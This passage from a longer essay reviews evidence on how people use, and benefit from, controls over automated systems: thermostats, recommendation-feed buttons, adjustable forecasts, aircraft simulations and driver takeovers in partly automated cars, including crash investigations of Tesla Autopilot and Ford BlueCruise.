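|---|---|---|
| The default already suits them | People who know how to use the control still leave it alone | Keep the default, and move the control out of the way for the few who want it |
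| They can't find it or can't work it | Use rises when the control becomes easier to find or work | Redesign the control |
| It doesn't work | Results are much the same whether or not people use it | Repair it, or remove it |
| It is for rare events | The situations that call for it seldom arise | Keep it if the losses it prevents outweigh its costs |

Designers can safely drop a control that doesn't work and that they can't fix. In the other cases, removing the control would hurt some users, even if only the minority the default doesn't suit.

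### Thermostats on permanent hold

A programmable thermostat follows a schedule that its owner enters, such as a lower temperature at night and while everyone is at work. *How People Actually Use Thermostats* (Meier, Aragon and colleagues, 2010) reports an online survey of 81 people, 89% of whom said they rarely or never set a weekday or weekend program. It also cites data that the manufacturer Carrier collected from 35,471 of its thermostats, 53% of which were on hold, a mode that suspends the schedule and keeps one temperature until somebody changes it. In a follow-up, *Usability of Residential Thermostats* (Meier and colleagues, 2011), photographs from another online survey showed about half of the programmable thermostats on long-term hold and about a fifth of all the thermostats displaying the wrong time.

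These figures are a poor argument against user control, because putting a thermostat on hold is itself an override. In the 2010 survey, 54% of respondents used the on/off switch at least once a week. People were controlling their heating and cooling by hand and leaving the automation unused. Entering a schedule is also a form of control, but it takes much more effort than pressing a switch.

One reason people seldom use these controls is that they are hard to use. Meier and colleagues asked six people to perform four tasks on two thermostats. Four of the six couldn't open the cover over one model's programming buttons without help, and only one chose the right mode for a two-week vacation. *Energy efficiency and the misuse of programmable thermostats* (Pritoni, Meier and colleagues, 2015) reported a survey of 192 people in the US. Among owners of programmable thermostats, 14% didn't know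 where the settings were, and another 25% knew where they were but not how to change them.

The same survey suggests that many households had little use for a daytime schedule. In 57% of households, somebody was at home nearly all the time and would have been cold if the heating were turned down during the day. Those households could still have saved energy by turning it down at night. But about a third of respondents believed, usually wrongly, that lowering the temperature at night or in an empty house uses more energy than keeping it constant, and a better keypad wouldn't change that belief.

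Some direct evidence also suggests that an easier interface isn't enough. According to the Garrison Institute, preliminary research at the Fraunhofer Center for Sustainable Energy Systems found that a thermostat's usability had no meaningful effect on how often people used its default energy-saving settings. Meier and colleagues describe earlier research that may explain this. It found that people who had turned the temperature down by hand kept doing so when they got a programmable thermostat, while others didn't start.

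In 2008 the US government's ENERGY STAR program, which endorses energy-saving products, concluded that homes with programmable thermostats weren't saving as much energy as expected, according to Berkeley Lab's *Measuring the Usability of Programmable Thermostats*. The program ended its endorsement of the thermostats the following year, but it also began work on a new specification. That seems sensible when low use has several causes, because the program withdrew the claim that the feature saves energy but didn't conclude that nobody wanted it.

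Surveys can also give the wrong usage rate. When Meier and colleagues studied 20 low-income homes in Wisconsin, 85% of respondents said they used their thermostats' programming features. Photographs showed that only 30% of the thermostats were running a program and 45% were on hold. A manufacturer that relied on customers' answers would have thought its scheduling feature was a success.

### Overrides that the machine learns from

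The Nest thermostat, which went on sale in 2011, was meant to work without people having to program it. It builds a schedule from the temperature changes people make, and uses a motion sensor to save energy when nobody seems to be home. Yang and Newman (2013), in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, interviewed 23 people in 19 households that had bought one. Ten households also kept diaries, most for three weeks.

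Making the controls easier increased their use. One woman had found her old thermostat so confusing that she wore a sweatshirt indoors in summer rather than change the setting. With the Nest, she and her husband adjusted the air conditioning from their phones. A designer looking at usage records from her old thermostat would have seen that she never touched the controls, and could easily have concluded that she was comfortable.

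More use didn't clearly save energy, though. Several people said they cared more about comfort, and one suspected that playing with the device had raised his bills. The control still gave its users the temperature they wanted. Whether that counts as success depends on whether the product is meant to provide comfort or reduce energy use.

The Nest's learning created another problem. One man turned the temperature down for his pregnant daughter, who was visiting and disliked the heat. The Nest learned this as a routine and repeated it after her visit. He told Yang and Newman that he felt he had lost control. He could find and work the control, but each use also changed what the thermostat would do on later days. Testing whether people can find the right button wouldn't reveal this problem.

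Another user noticed that his home had warmed to about 80°F because the Nest had wrongly classified him as away. He switched the sensing feature off. A week later he found that the air conditioning had run all day in an empty home. He regretted switching the feature off, but he left it off because he expected it to fail again. A usage log would record only that he had kept the feature off.

Yang and Newman suggest letting users mark a change as an exception, so that the thermostat obeys it without learning from it. Most people would seldom use this control, but it would have been just what the man with the visiting daughter needed. Yang and Newman acknowledge that users may not always know at the time whether a change is an exception. The participants were also mostly affluent and technically skilled, and they had the first version of the Nest. Later models may guess better, but Yang and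 Newman argue that more data can't fully solve the problem because a sensor can't detect why somebody turned a dial.

How often people want a say may depend on how serious a mistake would be. In *Exploring the Design Space of User-System Communication for Smart-home Routine Assistants*, Chiang, Chou and colleagues (2020) had 20 people in Taiwan act out situations, such as coming home tired and wanting the light on, in a laboratory that looked like a living room. A researcher behind the scenes operated the appliances as if an AI had predicted what the participants wanted. Most participants wanted the system to act without asking when it was confident and to ask permission when it wasn't. They minded a wrong guess less if it was easy to reverse, and one said that the system should always ask before turning on the gas.

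If a designer followed these preferences, people would approve or refuse very few actions, and the low rate would mean that the design was working. The study can't show how often people would respond in practice, because it recorded reactions in a laboratory over about 90 minutes. Like the busy reviewer's flags, the design would miss mistakes that the system made with high confidence, and those mistakes annoyed participants most.

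Some participants tried to steer the system without using the controls provided. One stared at the lamp, hoping the camera would notice, and others proposed moving the television or its remote away from the air conditioner's remote to make their intentions clearer. A count of button presses would miss all of this, so it would underestimate how much people wanted to control the system, perhaps most where the buttons were worst.

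### Feed controls that do little or nothing

YouTube lets people reject a recommended video in several ways. In *Does This Button Work?*, a report for the Mozilla Foundation, Ricks and McCrosky (2022) tested whether doing so affects later recommendations. They used data from 22,722 volunteers and included a randomized experiment. They counted a recommendation as bad if the video resembled one the volunteer had already rejected.

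According to Mozilla, YouTube's "Don't recommend channel" button prevented 43% of bad recommendations, removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%, "Dislike" prevented 12%, and "Not interested" prevented 11%. People have good reason to give up on a button that stops one unwanted video in nine, so low usage doesn't show that they are indifferent to their recommendations or happy with them. YouTube may have changed how the buttons work since 2022, so these percentages may be out of date.

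YouTube objected, in a statement quoted by 9to5Google, that its controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints" because doing so could create echo chambers. That is a fair reply to anyone who expects one click to remove a whole subject. It is less convincing for a volunteer who removed a video about a grandmother's diet of cookie dough from the watch history. Over the next three months, the same video appeared again, along with dozens of similar medical stories. If removing a video from the history only stops it from influencing later recommendations, YouTube should say so. Mozilla recommends explaining clearly what each control does and giving users' feedback more weight.

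When official controls fail, people find other ways to get what they want. Some of Mozilla's survey participants logged out, opened new accounts or used privacy tools to manage their recommendations. In *The illusion of control* (2018), Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues found that people often dealt with unwanted social media posts by scrolling quickly. Using the existing settings made little difference to their satisfaction.

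For the 2018 paper, Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues built an experimental feed with settings that either worked or behaved randomly. The paper's better-known result is that people were more satisfied with the feed when it had settings, whether or not the settings worked. If the feed didn't change as they expected, they often blamed themselves. A company could therefore get good ratings for a control that does nothing, and its users might not complain.

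A later experiment found a much weaker effect. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (2025), Hsu, Koshy and colleagues had 762 US adults browse a Twitter feed with a working setting, a fake one or none. The fake setting, a slider that supposedly controlled how popular the posts were, raised satisfaction only slightly, and a follow-up with 123 Twitter users found the same small effect. The team included Kristen Vaccaro and set out to address weaknesses in the 2018 study, so the smaller estimate is probably the better one.

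Hsu and colleagues' experiment also tested whether people like having a control available even if they never use it. When the slider was available, satisfaction rose only among people who used it. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, published in Psychological Science, reports 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, in which having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get what they wanted unless it actually improved their chances.

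Designers therefore shouldn't assume that an unused control reassures people. It may when the stakes are higher, since a passenger could care much more about an emergency stop than a reader does about the popularity of posts. But in general, a seldom-used control has to be justified by what happens when somebody uses it.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling. If few people choose that version, they may prefer the profiled feed, but they may also not know about the option, or the platform may have made the alternative dull. A regulator could learn more by having the platform ask a random sample of users to try both feeds and then choose one, with neither preselected. If most of them chose the profiled feed, that would be good evidence that the default suits them.

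### The value of a control for rare events

Some controls are for events that most users never experience, like the firefighter's key in an elevator. Suppose a driverless shuttle has a stop button, and once in 10,000 trips a passenger uses it to prevent a $50,000 loss. The button is worth an average of $5 a trip, before subtracting its costs. Someone who takes 500 trips a year would use it this way about once in 20 years, so nearly every passenger could truthfully say they had never needed it.

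In a trial of 10,000 trips, there is about a 37% chance that nobody will have occasion to make a useful press. The operator would need about 30,000 trips to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A short trial with no useful presses is therefore weak evidence that the button is worthless.

The $5 has to be set against the cost of the button and the harm that people do by pressing it needlessly:

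net value per trip = (rate of useful presses × loss averted) − (rate of needless presses × harm of each) − cost of the button per trip

Suppose the button costs $0.50 a trip to install and maintain, and passengers press it needlessly once in 500 trips. The table shows three possible results, in dollars per trip.

| Situation | Losses averted | Harm from needless presses | Cost of button | Net value |
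|---|---|---|---|---|
| A needless press causes $200 of delay | 5.00 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 4.10 |
| A needless press causes $3,000 of harm on average, because some lead to collisions | 5.00 | 6.00 | 0.50 | −1.50 |
| A needless press causes $200 of delay, and automatic braking would avert 80% of the losses anyway | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

In all three situations, needless presses outnumber useful ones by at least 20 to 1. The button is well worth having in the first row because a useful press saves far more than a needless one costs. It would stop being worth having if the average needless press did more than $2,250 of harm.

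Even then, removing the button may not be the best answer. The operator could have the shuttle pull over gently instead of braking hard, or put the button under a cover. If most passengers couldn't open the cover in time, like the people who struggled with the thermostat, the operator would avoid the needless presses but also lose most of the $5.

The last row best supports critics who want fewer controls. As automation gets better at handling emergencies, a person can prevent fewer losses, and a button that was once worth $4.10 a trip may be worth barely more than it costs. As in the example of the doctor and the AI that both check for a disease, the button adds most if passengers can notice dangers that the sensors miss, such as a coat caught in the door.

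Even a control that people use only once can have a lasting effect. One of the Nest owners learned from his energy history that his cooling was on for at least ten hours a day. He set the thermostat one degree higher, which cut this to six or seven hours. He benefited from this every hot day afterwards, though a log would record only one small adjustment.

### Use when it was needed

Usage rates can still be informative, since a default probably doesn't suit people if they constantly change it. But a rate alone can't show whether people are in control, because it doesn't measure how often they should have stepped in.

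Suppose two products each make 10,000 decisions, and users of each override 20 of them, a usage rate of 0.2%. For both products, 18 of the overrides correct a mistake and two are needless. The first product makes 20 mistakes in all, so its users catch 90% of them. The second makes 200, so its users catch 9%.

Judging a seldom-used control requires knowing how often users intervene when intervention is needed. Few studies of thermostats or feeds measure this, because it requires examining the cases in which users did nothing. Without the same information, it is hard to interpret how often users interrupt AI agents.

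Researchers can find such cases by using diaries, as Yang and Newman did. Participants recorded when they left home and came back, and the researchers compared this with records of when the heating or cooling ran. In four of the ten diary households, the Nest had at some point failed to detect that everyone was out and wasted energy. One woman found out only after several days, during the hottest week. She could have set the Nest to "away" by hand at any time, but she didn't know she needed to.

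Koehler, Ziebart and colleagues (2013) gave ten people feedback on their energy use and remote control of their heating for three months, and scored how accurately they controlled it. Accuracy was 78.8%, 6.3% better than without the system. The sample is tiny, but accuracy is closer to the right measure than how often people used the control, because it reflects whether they had the heating set correctly.

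This method works for heating because people leave home nearly every day, which gives researchers plenty of cases to check. Real emergencies are too rare to study this way. To find out whether people would use an emergency control in time, researchers have to stage failures, preferably without telling participants when to expect one.

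## Experiments that varied how much control users had

Usage records cover only the controls a product already has, but an experimenter can give some people more control than others over the same automation and compare the results. Shneiderman's side needs this kind of evidence because elevators and phone cameras show only that a product can combine automation with control, not how much the control contributes.

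Experiments that vary user control can measure how satisfied people are, whether they choose to use the automation, and how good the results are. These measures don't always improve together. For example, someone may enjoy adjusting a forecast but make it less accurate. *Controllable Complementarity* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2025) observes that research on people working with AI often puts objective performance ahead of people's preferences. *Beyond Task Performance* (Kille, Robens and colleagues, 2025) similarly points out that researchers know more about how automation affects performance than about how it affects people's experience of working with it. By contrast, the best-known experiments on user control tend to have clearer results about preferences than about performance.

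### Fixing the machine's mistakes by hand

When an automated tool gets something wrong, its user can run it again or correct the result by hand. *Automation Accuracy Is Good, but High Controllability May Be Better* (Roy et al., 2019) argues that this choice depends on how accurate the automation seems and on its controllability, which is how easily and how far people can change its results by hand. The study tested this on 750 people recruited online, in a game-like task, which the textbook chapter *Automation* describes as operating a simulated crane.

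When participants had a lot of control, they were equally satisfied even if the automation was very inaccurate. They also strongly preferred manual control to automation, even though working by hand was much slower, and even when the manual controls were very poor.

A designer who agrees with Shneiderman can cite this as evidence that good controls protect people from bad automation. A sceptic can reply that people chose the slower method even when its controls were bad, so liking control doesn't show that it helps them. The two sides rely on different measures, because the controls did well on satisfaction but badly on speed.

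The experiment is weaker evidence than it seems that high automation and high control can be combined. People who take over by hand give up automation to get control, which is the trade-off that Shneiderman denies. If participants with good controls mostly ignored the automation, that alone would keep their satisfaction the same, however accurate the automation was. Better support for Shneiderman would come from people who kept using the automation and used the controls to improve its output.

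Preferring the slower method isn't necessarily a mistake, though. Suppose an automated attempt takes 5 seconds and works one time in five, while doing the job by hand always takes 40 seconds. Repeating the automated attempt until it works takes 25 seconds on average. But about one time in six, the first eight attempts all fail, and the user would have done better to start by hand. Some people may accept a slower average to avoid that risk. The calculation also assumes every attempt has a fresh chance of success, but real software may repeat the same mistake every time. The participants may also have enjoyed operating the crane themselves.

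### Forecasts that people can adjust slightly

Employees often refuse to use accurate forecasting software that their employers have bought. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake, and that they often choose the human even after seeing the algorithm do better. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), by the same researchers, tested whether people would accept an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts.

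Participants predicted real high-school students' percentile ranks on a standardized maths test from nine facts about each student. They could rely on a statistical model that used the same facts. The researchers told them, truthfully, that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Participants earned a larger bonus for more accurate forecasts.

In a laboratory study of 288 people, only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. When they could change each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it. When they could replace 10 of the 20 forecasts with their own, 73% chose it. Participants with either option made more accurate forecasts on average than those who had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all.

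An online study of 816 people then varied the limit on changes.

| Largest change allowed | Participants who chose the model | Average change by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.33 |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.61 |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.00 |

Being able to change the forecasts mattered a lot, but how much people could change them made no detectable difference. Even people who could change a forecast by only 2 percentiles used about two-thirds of that allowance on average. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control over the forecasts rather than greater control. They acknowledge that a limit of 1 or 20 percentiles might have produced a different result.

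In the first round of another online study with 818 people, the researchers randomly assigned participants to use a model's forecasts unchanged, change them by up to 10 percentiles, or change them freely. People who could make changes were more satisfied with the process, but those with complete freedom were no more satisfied than those with a limit. Unlimited changes made the forecasts significantly less accurate than the model's own, while limited changes made no significant difference. So limiting overrides can protect accuracy without making people less satisfied.

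Participants then chose a method for a second round. Those who used only their own judgement were off by an average of 24.5 percentiles. The average error was 20.3 for people who changed the model's forecasts freely, 17.9 for those who changed them within the limit, and 18.2 for those who did not change them.

Combining these errors with the choices in the previous study gives a rough idea of why control improved the results. If 47% of people use the model unchanged and everyone else relies on their own judgement, the average error is about 21.5 percentiles. If 70% instead use the model with limited changes, it falls to about 19.9. If everyone uses the model unchanged, it falls further, to 18.2. The calculation is rough because people chose their own methods in the second round, and those who chose the model may have differed from those who didn't.

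The gain therefore came mainly from more people using the model, not from the changes they made to it. An employer who can require staff to use a forecast might get little extra accuracy by letting them adjust it. A company whose customers can ignore its software has a better reason to allow adjustments, even if the adjustments themselves don't help.

Having had some control also seems to make people more willing to give it up. In the second round, 30% of those who had been able to change the model's forecasts chose to use them unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had only watched the model. However, only the people who made changes learned how accurate their own forecasts were, which Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge may have contributed to the difference.

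People want control over forecasts from other people as well as from algorithms. In another experiment, letting people change forecasts by up to 5 percentiles increased the share who chose the algorithm's forecasts from 46% to 69%. The share who chose another person's forecasts rose by a similar amount, from 21% to 41%.

These results also show why designers shouldn't treat acceptance as a measure of control. People who can adjust a forecast by only 2 percentiles have almost no power over it when it is typically wrong by 17.5. If a bank let its reviewers raise a credit score by two points out of 100, the reviewers might like the system better, but the nurse would probably still be refused a loan.

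Participants also had no information that the model lacked, so they had little chance of improving its forecasts. The spare-parts merchants who raised profits may have had information about demand that the algorithm lacked. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that larger adjustments may improve accuracy when forecasters have extra information, and say a study of professional forecasters would be especially useful.

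### Suggestions alongside the user's own work

Jeffrey Heer, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, looks for ways to automate part of a task without taking the task away from the user. In his slides *Agency + Automation*, he acknowledges that automated methods can be biased or wrong, and can erode people's expertise. He also acknowledges that users make mistakes and often give too much weight to the small part of a problem they can see. He proposes building a model of the task into the interface, including the user's possible actions and goals, so that the software can offer help that fits what the user is doing.

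Heer's three applications are cleaning data, exploring it with charts, and translating text. For translation, he cites Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who wrote in 1960 that fully automatic, high-quality translation was not a reasonable goal. Bar-Hillel thought the main problem was to find the best division of labour between a machine and a human editor. Machine translation has since become far better than Bar-Hillel expected, so the machine should probably now do a larger share of the work. Designers may have to keep reconsidering the division as the software improves.

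Heer describes Voyager, a system for exploring data through charts. Analysts build charts by hand, and the software suggests related ones based on what they are viewing. It ranks the suggestions partly by how accurately people can read each kind of chart. For example, people compare the lengths of bars more accurately than the areas of circles. The suggestions add to manual exploration instead of replacing it, so the analyst loses nothing by having them. This makes Voyager a good example of high automation and high control in the same task.

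People saw more than four times as many sets of variables with Voyager as with existing tools, and interacted with more than twice as many. One user said the suggestions sped up exploration a lot. Another liked them but shared the critics' worry, saying "I start thinking less".

These results show that people explored more, but not that they reached better conclusions. If each chart of random data has a 5% chance of appearing to show a pattern, someone who looks at 20 such charts has a 64% chance of seeing at least one false pattern, and someone who looks at 80 has a 98% chance. Heer recognizes this danger and says the aim is to help people consider their data systematically without causing more false discoveries. To test that, researchers could give analysts data containing both real and random patterns, then count how many of each they report.

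The comparison with existing tools also can't show how much the analysts' control mattered. A more useful comparison would include a version of Voyager that made the same suggestions but didn't let people build their own charts.

### The feeling of causing a result

The sense of agency is psychologists' term for the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects. In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) measured it by asking people to what extent they had caused an outcome and to estimate the time between an action and its effect. People usually judge this gap to be shorter when they act voluntarily than when they make the same movement involuntarily, so a longer estimate suggests a weaker sense of agency.

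Thirteen people with no particular flying expertise supervised a simulated aircraft. When the software detected another aircraft in the way, avoiding it meant choosing a new heading, entering it with a scroll wheel, and pressing a button to carry it out. In the least automated version, the participant did all three steps. In the other versions, the software chose the heading, chose and entered it, or did all three steps while the participant watched.

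The more steps the software performed, the longer participants estimated the delay to be before a message showed whether the manoeuvre had worked. With each increase in automation, they also gave lower ratings of how much they had caused the manoeuvre. The two measures correlated strongly within individuals, at −0.84 on average. But the time estimates showed no effect of automation at the shortest delay, 0.75 seconds.

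This experiment is good evidence that people feel less responsible for an outcome when they do less to bring it about. It is weaker evidence that automation must reduce the sense of control, because participants gained no new control when the software took over a step. Automation increased and control decreased at the same time, so the experiment can't show which change weakened the sense of control. Berberian and colleagues left for later research whether people with a stronger sense of agency perform better.

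A later experiment found that a high level of automation does not necessarily reduce the feeling of control. In *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021) had 60 people use a joystick to keep a cursor on the centre of a moving bar. The software reduced their errors by a fixed percentage. At 90% automation, a participant who was 50 pixels off target saw the cursor only 5 pixels off. After each trial, participants rated how much they had controlled the cursor.

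Participants in a study by Ueda and colleagues felt more in control with 33% automation than with none. From 66% to 90%, their ratings did not differ significantly from those without automation. They felt less in control than without automation only at 95% and above. The researchers conclude that a small contribution from people may be enough to maintain their sense of agency, as long as they keep operating the device.

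The result fits Shneiderman's point about anti-lock brakes, which do part of the driver's work but help the car go where the driver wants. Participants didn't know about the automation, however, so they may have given themselves credit for the software's corrections. But Ueda and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Inoue and colleagues in which assistance increased the sense of agency even though participants knew about it.

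A more serious objection is that people can feel in control while their own performance gets worse. Ueda and colleagues plot an example in which one participant's joystick movements strayed further from the target as automation increased, though the cursor on the screen stayed close to it. If the software had suddenly stopped helping, that participant would probably have performed worse than they expected.

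People can overestimate or underestimate their control. Cimolino et al. (2023) studied people who didn't normally play video games as they played two partly automated action games. Some players thought they controlled actions that they couldn't control, while others stopped believing they could control the games at all. Ratings of perceived control are therefore useful for studying people's experience, but they can't replace a test of what people can get the system to do.

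### Text and image generators

Generative AI is well suited to varying control without changing the automation. Text and image generators can both produce finished work from a short instruction. The user can then change any word of the text, but someone who can't draw may only be able to move a figure's arm by requesting another picture, which may change everything else too. Some image tools solve this by letting the user regenerate only a selected area.

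An experimenter could give everyone the same image model and instruction box, but let only some people edit selected areas as well. Any difference in the results would then come from the controls and how people used them. *Pros and Cons of Controllability* (Jameson and Schwarzkopf, 2002) reports a similar comparison with 18 users of a conference website that recommended events. The site either updated its recommendations automatically or let users control the updating.

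If the older crane results carry over to image generators, people should tolerate many mistakes from a generator that lets them edit small areas. If the older forecasting results carry over, even a few simple editing tools should make people more willing to use an image generator, whether or not their pictures improve. But a mistake in a well-written paragraph can be harder to notice than a misplaced crane, and easy editing doesn't help a reader who misses the mistake. Controllability may therefore do less for accuracy in generated text than in the crane game.

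### A decisive experiment

An experiment that could decide between Shneiderman and his critics would have to vary automation and control separately and last long enough for people's attention and skill to decline. A company that answers customers' complaints could, for example, randomly assign its workers to one of four systems.

| | Low control | High control |
|---|---|---|
| Low automation | The worker looks up the refund in a table and copies out a standard letter, and can change neither | The worker decides on the refund and writes the letter |
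| High automation | Software decides on the refund and writes the letter, and the worker can only send it or ask for another | The same software does the same work, but the worker can change the refund or the wording and set rules for later letters |

Both highly automated systems should use the same AI model and respond equally quickly. Otherwise, workers might prefer one system only because its timing suits them better. In research at Cambridge, Yu found that timing can change people's stress, confidence and sense of control.

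The company would need several measures of performance:

- Accuracy: how often the refund is right, and how readers who don't know which system produced a letter rate it.
- Overrides: how many of the software's mistakes workers correct, and how many of its correct decisions they spoil.
- Control: whether workers can produce an unusual letter on request, and how long it takes them.
- Skill: how well workers answer complaints without the software, before the experiment and again six months later.

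The company should record satisfaction separately and, after some months, let workers choose which system to keep. It should also save the software's first draft of every letter. Comparing the drafts with the letters workers send would show whether workers improved on what the software would have done alone.

Some complaints should include facts that the software doesn't have, such as something a customer said on the phone. Otherwise, the experiment would have the same limitation as the forecasting studies. The company should also test the software at different levels of accuracy, because overrides that improve a poor system can make a good one worse.

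If Shneiderman is right, the system with high automation and high control will produce better letters than the other three, and its workers will still be able to get the results they want. Bainbridge's argument implies that workers on both highly automated systems will catch fewer mistakes as the months pass and get worse at answering complaints by themselves. Both could be right, in which case the company would have to weigh better letters now against its workers becoming less able to do without the software.

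To measure the decline, the company could plant wrong refunds in the software's drafts and, before the letters reached customers, intercept any errors that workers missed. If workers caught 80% of these errors in the first month, the company would need about 290 planted errors in each of the first and sixth months to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 70%, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. A worker who handles 50 letters a day, one of them with a planted error, would see about 20 planted errors a month. The company would therefore need at least 15 workers on each highly automated system, and probably more, because one worker's results are likely to resemble each other. The laboratory forecasting study and the joystick experiment each took about 20 minutes per person, far too short for anyone to lose a skill.

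## Cars and aircraft, where control must be taken in seconds

A driver whose car is heading for a stopped truck may have only a few seconds to act, while a worker who notices a wrong refund can fix it before the letter goes out. At 30 metres a second (108 km/h, or 67 mph), a driver who needs three seconds to take over travels 90 metres before doing anything. Stopping then takes another 64 metres with hard braking on a dry road, assuming the car slows by 7 metres per second every second.

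The table shows what happens if the truck is 150 metres ahead when the driver needs to take over.

| Time to take over | Distance covered before braking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 60 m | The car stops about 26 m short |
| 3 seconds | 90 m | The car hits the truck at about 28 km/h |
| 4 seconds | 120 m | The car hits the truck at about 79 km/h |
| 5 seconds | 150 m | The car hits the truck at 108 km/h |

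The fourth second makes the difference between a crash most people would survive and one that could easily kill. So whether a driver "can take over at any time" depends on how quickly people take over in practice.

### How long drivers take

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They measured takeover time from the moment the car asked the driver to take over, or a dangerous event began, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest average came from a study that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had no reason to hurry.

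Drivers holding a device such as a phone took 1.33 seconds longer to take over than those who weren't, and a car going 30 metres a second travels another 40 metres in that time. Drivers who had already taken over once in the same experiment were a second faster. In a handful of studies, drivers who had closed their eyes beforehand took 1.19 seconds longer, and drivers took over 1.41 seconds faster with a warning sound than with a purely visual warning.

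People also took over faster when the situation was more urgent, so a slow takeover sometimes only means that the driver saw no need to rush. This makes the evidence a little more encouraging for Shneiderman's side. But averages hide the slowest drivers, who matter most for safety. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that individual drivers could take much longer than the mean, and that collisions are outliers. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and people in a simulator probably expect something to happen.

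A driver who takes over quickly may still drive poorly at first. One earlier review that Zhang and colleagues discuss concluded that a fully distracted driver needs at least seven seconds' warning, and another suggested ten. In a 2014 simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues, drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. A car at 30 metres a second would travel more than a kilometre in that time. Fatigue and alcohol can make driving after a takeover even worse.

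A ten-second warning requires the car to recognize trouble 300 metres ahead, so the driver's control depends on how early the car detects it. Detection can fail in the same conditions where the driver is needed. According to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, a CarComplaints.com article, US regulators found crashes in which Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software had not warned drivers in time that fog or other poor visibility was beyond its limits. Despite its name, FSD requires the driver to supervise it constantly.

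### Drivers who had time but weren't watching

The best-documented early case is a crash near Williston, Florida, in May 2016. A Tesla Model S was running on Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but leaves the driver responsible for watching the road (SAE Level 2). A truck turned left across the car's path. The car hit the trailer at 74 mph and passed underneath it, killing the driver.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and makes recommendations but can't make rules, examined a collision between a truck and a car using Autopilot. *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) gives the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention, which resulted from overreliance on automation. Autopilot was not designed to recognize a truck crossing the car's path.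 The car driver could have seen the truck in time, but made no attempt to brake or steer, according to the car's data.

The investigators also blamed the design for letting the driver stop paying attention for so long. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time. He could also use Autopilot on roads that Tesla's manual advised against. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers make such systems work only in the conditions they were designed for. Such an interlock would protect drivers who never read the manual.

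In a concurring statement that the chairman joined, NTSB board member Christopher Hart warned against automation introduced "because we can". Shneiderman attributes this warning to the NTSB itself. Hart also raised a problem that is hard to solve through design. If a driver doesn't respond to warnings, a car that stops in its lane may cause a pile-up, but one that keeps going may hit whatever is in front of it.

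Drivers in such crashes often have more time than the average driver needs to respond. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), investigators had enough data on 109 frontal crashes to measure how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, and for over ten seconds in 19. In a partly overlapping set of 135 crashes, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

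Bainbridge would predict this of people who only watch, as would Canellas and Haga. However, the investigators looked only at crashes, so their figures leave out drivers who noticed a hazard and braked in time. The figures show how supervision fails, but not how often.

Some of NHTSA's findings also support Shneiderman's view that the details of an interface matter. Tesla's automatic steering resisted drivers who tried to adjust it by hand, and switched off if they pushed harder. In other manufacturers' cars that NHTSA tested, the driver could steer for a moment and the assistance then resumed by itself. Tesla's design can discourage drivers from taking part in the driving, and it also made accidental overrides dangerous. In 55 crashes, the driver seemed to have switched off the automatic steering without realizing it while the cruise control kept the car moving, and 43 of these cars crashed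 within five seconds.

### Whether a camera can keep a driver attentive

After the 2016 crash, the NTSB concluded that sensing force on the steering wheel is a poor way to check attention, because a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road. NHTSA later found that drivers had crashed while meeting Tesla's requirements for staying engaged. In December 2023, Tesla recalled more than two million cars for a software update meant to strengthen Autopilot's warnings and controls. Quartz reported that NHTSA soon opened another investigation into whether the update was adequate, partly because cars that had it were still crashing.

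A camera that watches the driver's eyes is an improvement, but a car that has one can still misjudge whether the driver is paying attention. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes in 2024 that killed three people. In both, a Ford using the company's BlueCruise system hit stationary vehicles at over 70 mph at night, and neither the driver nor the car braked. One driver was distracted by the car's touchscreen. The other was impaired and probably using her phone.

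In Ford's camera system, a brief glance at the road reset the timer for the distraction warning, so a driver could look away repeatedly without setting it off. The system also couldn't distinguish between a driver looking at the road and one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight. Both drivers could therefore have passed the system's test without paying attention.

A better test might add up how long a driver has looked away over, say, the last half-minute, instead of starting again after every glance. The NTSB says the US urgently needs performance standards for driver monitoring, and notes that Europe's car-safety ratings and the US insurers' research institute already use stricter tests. Applying the same standard to good and bad systems would also show how much the problem depends on design. If drivers under strict monitoring still react too late, that would be strong evidence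 for the critics.

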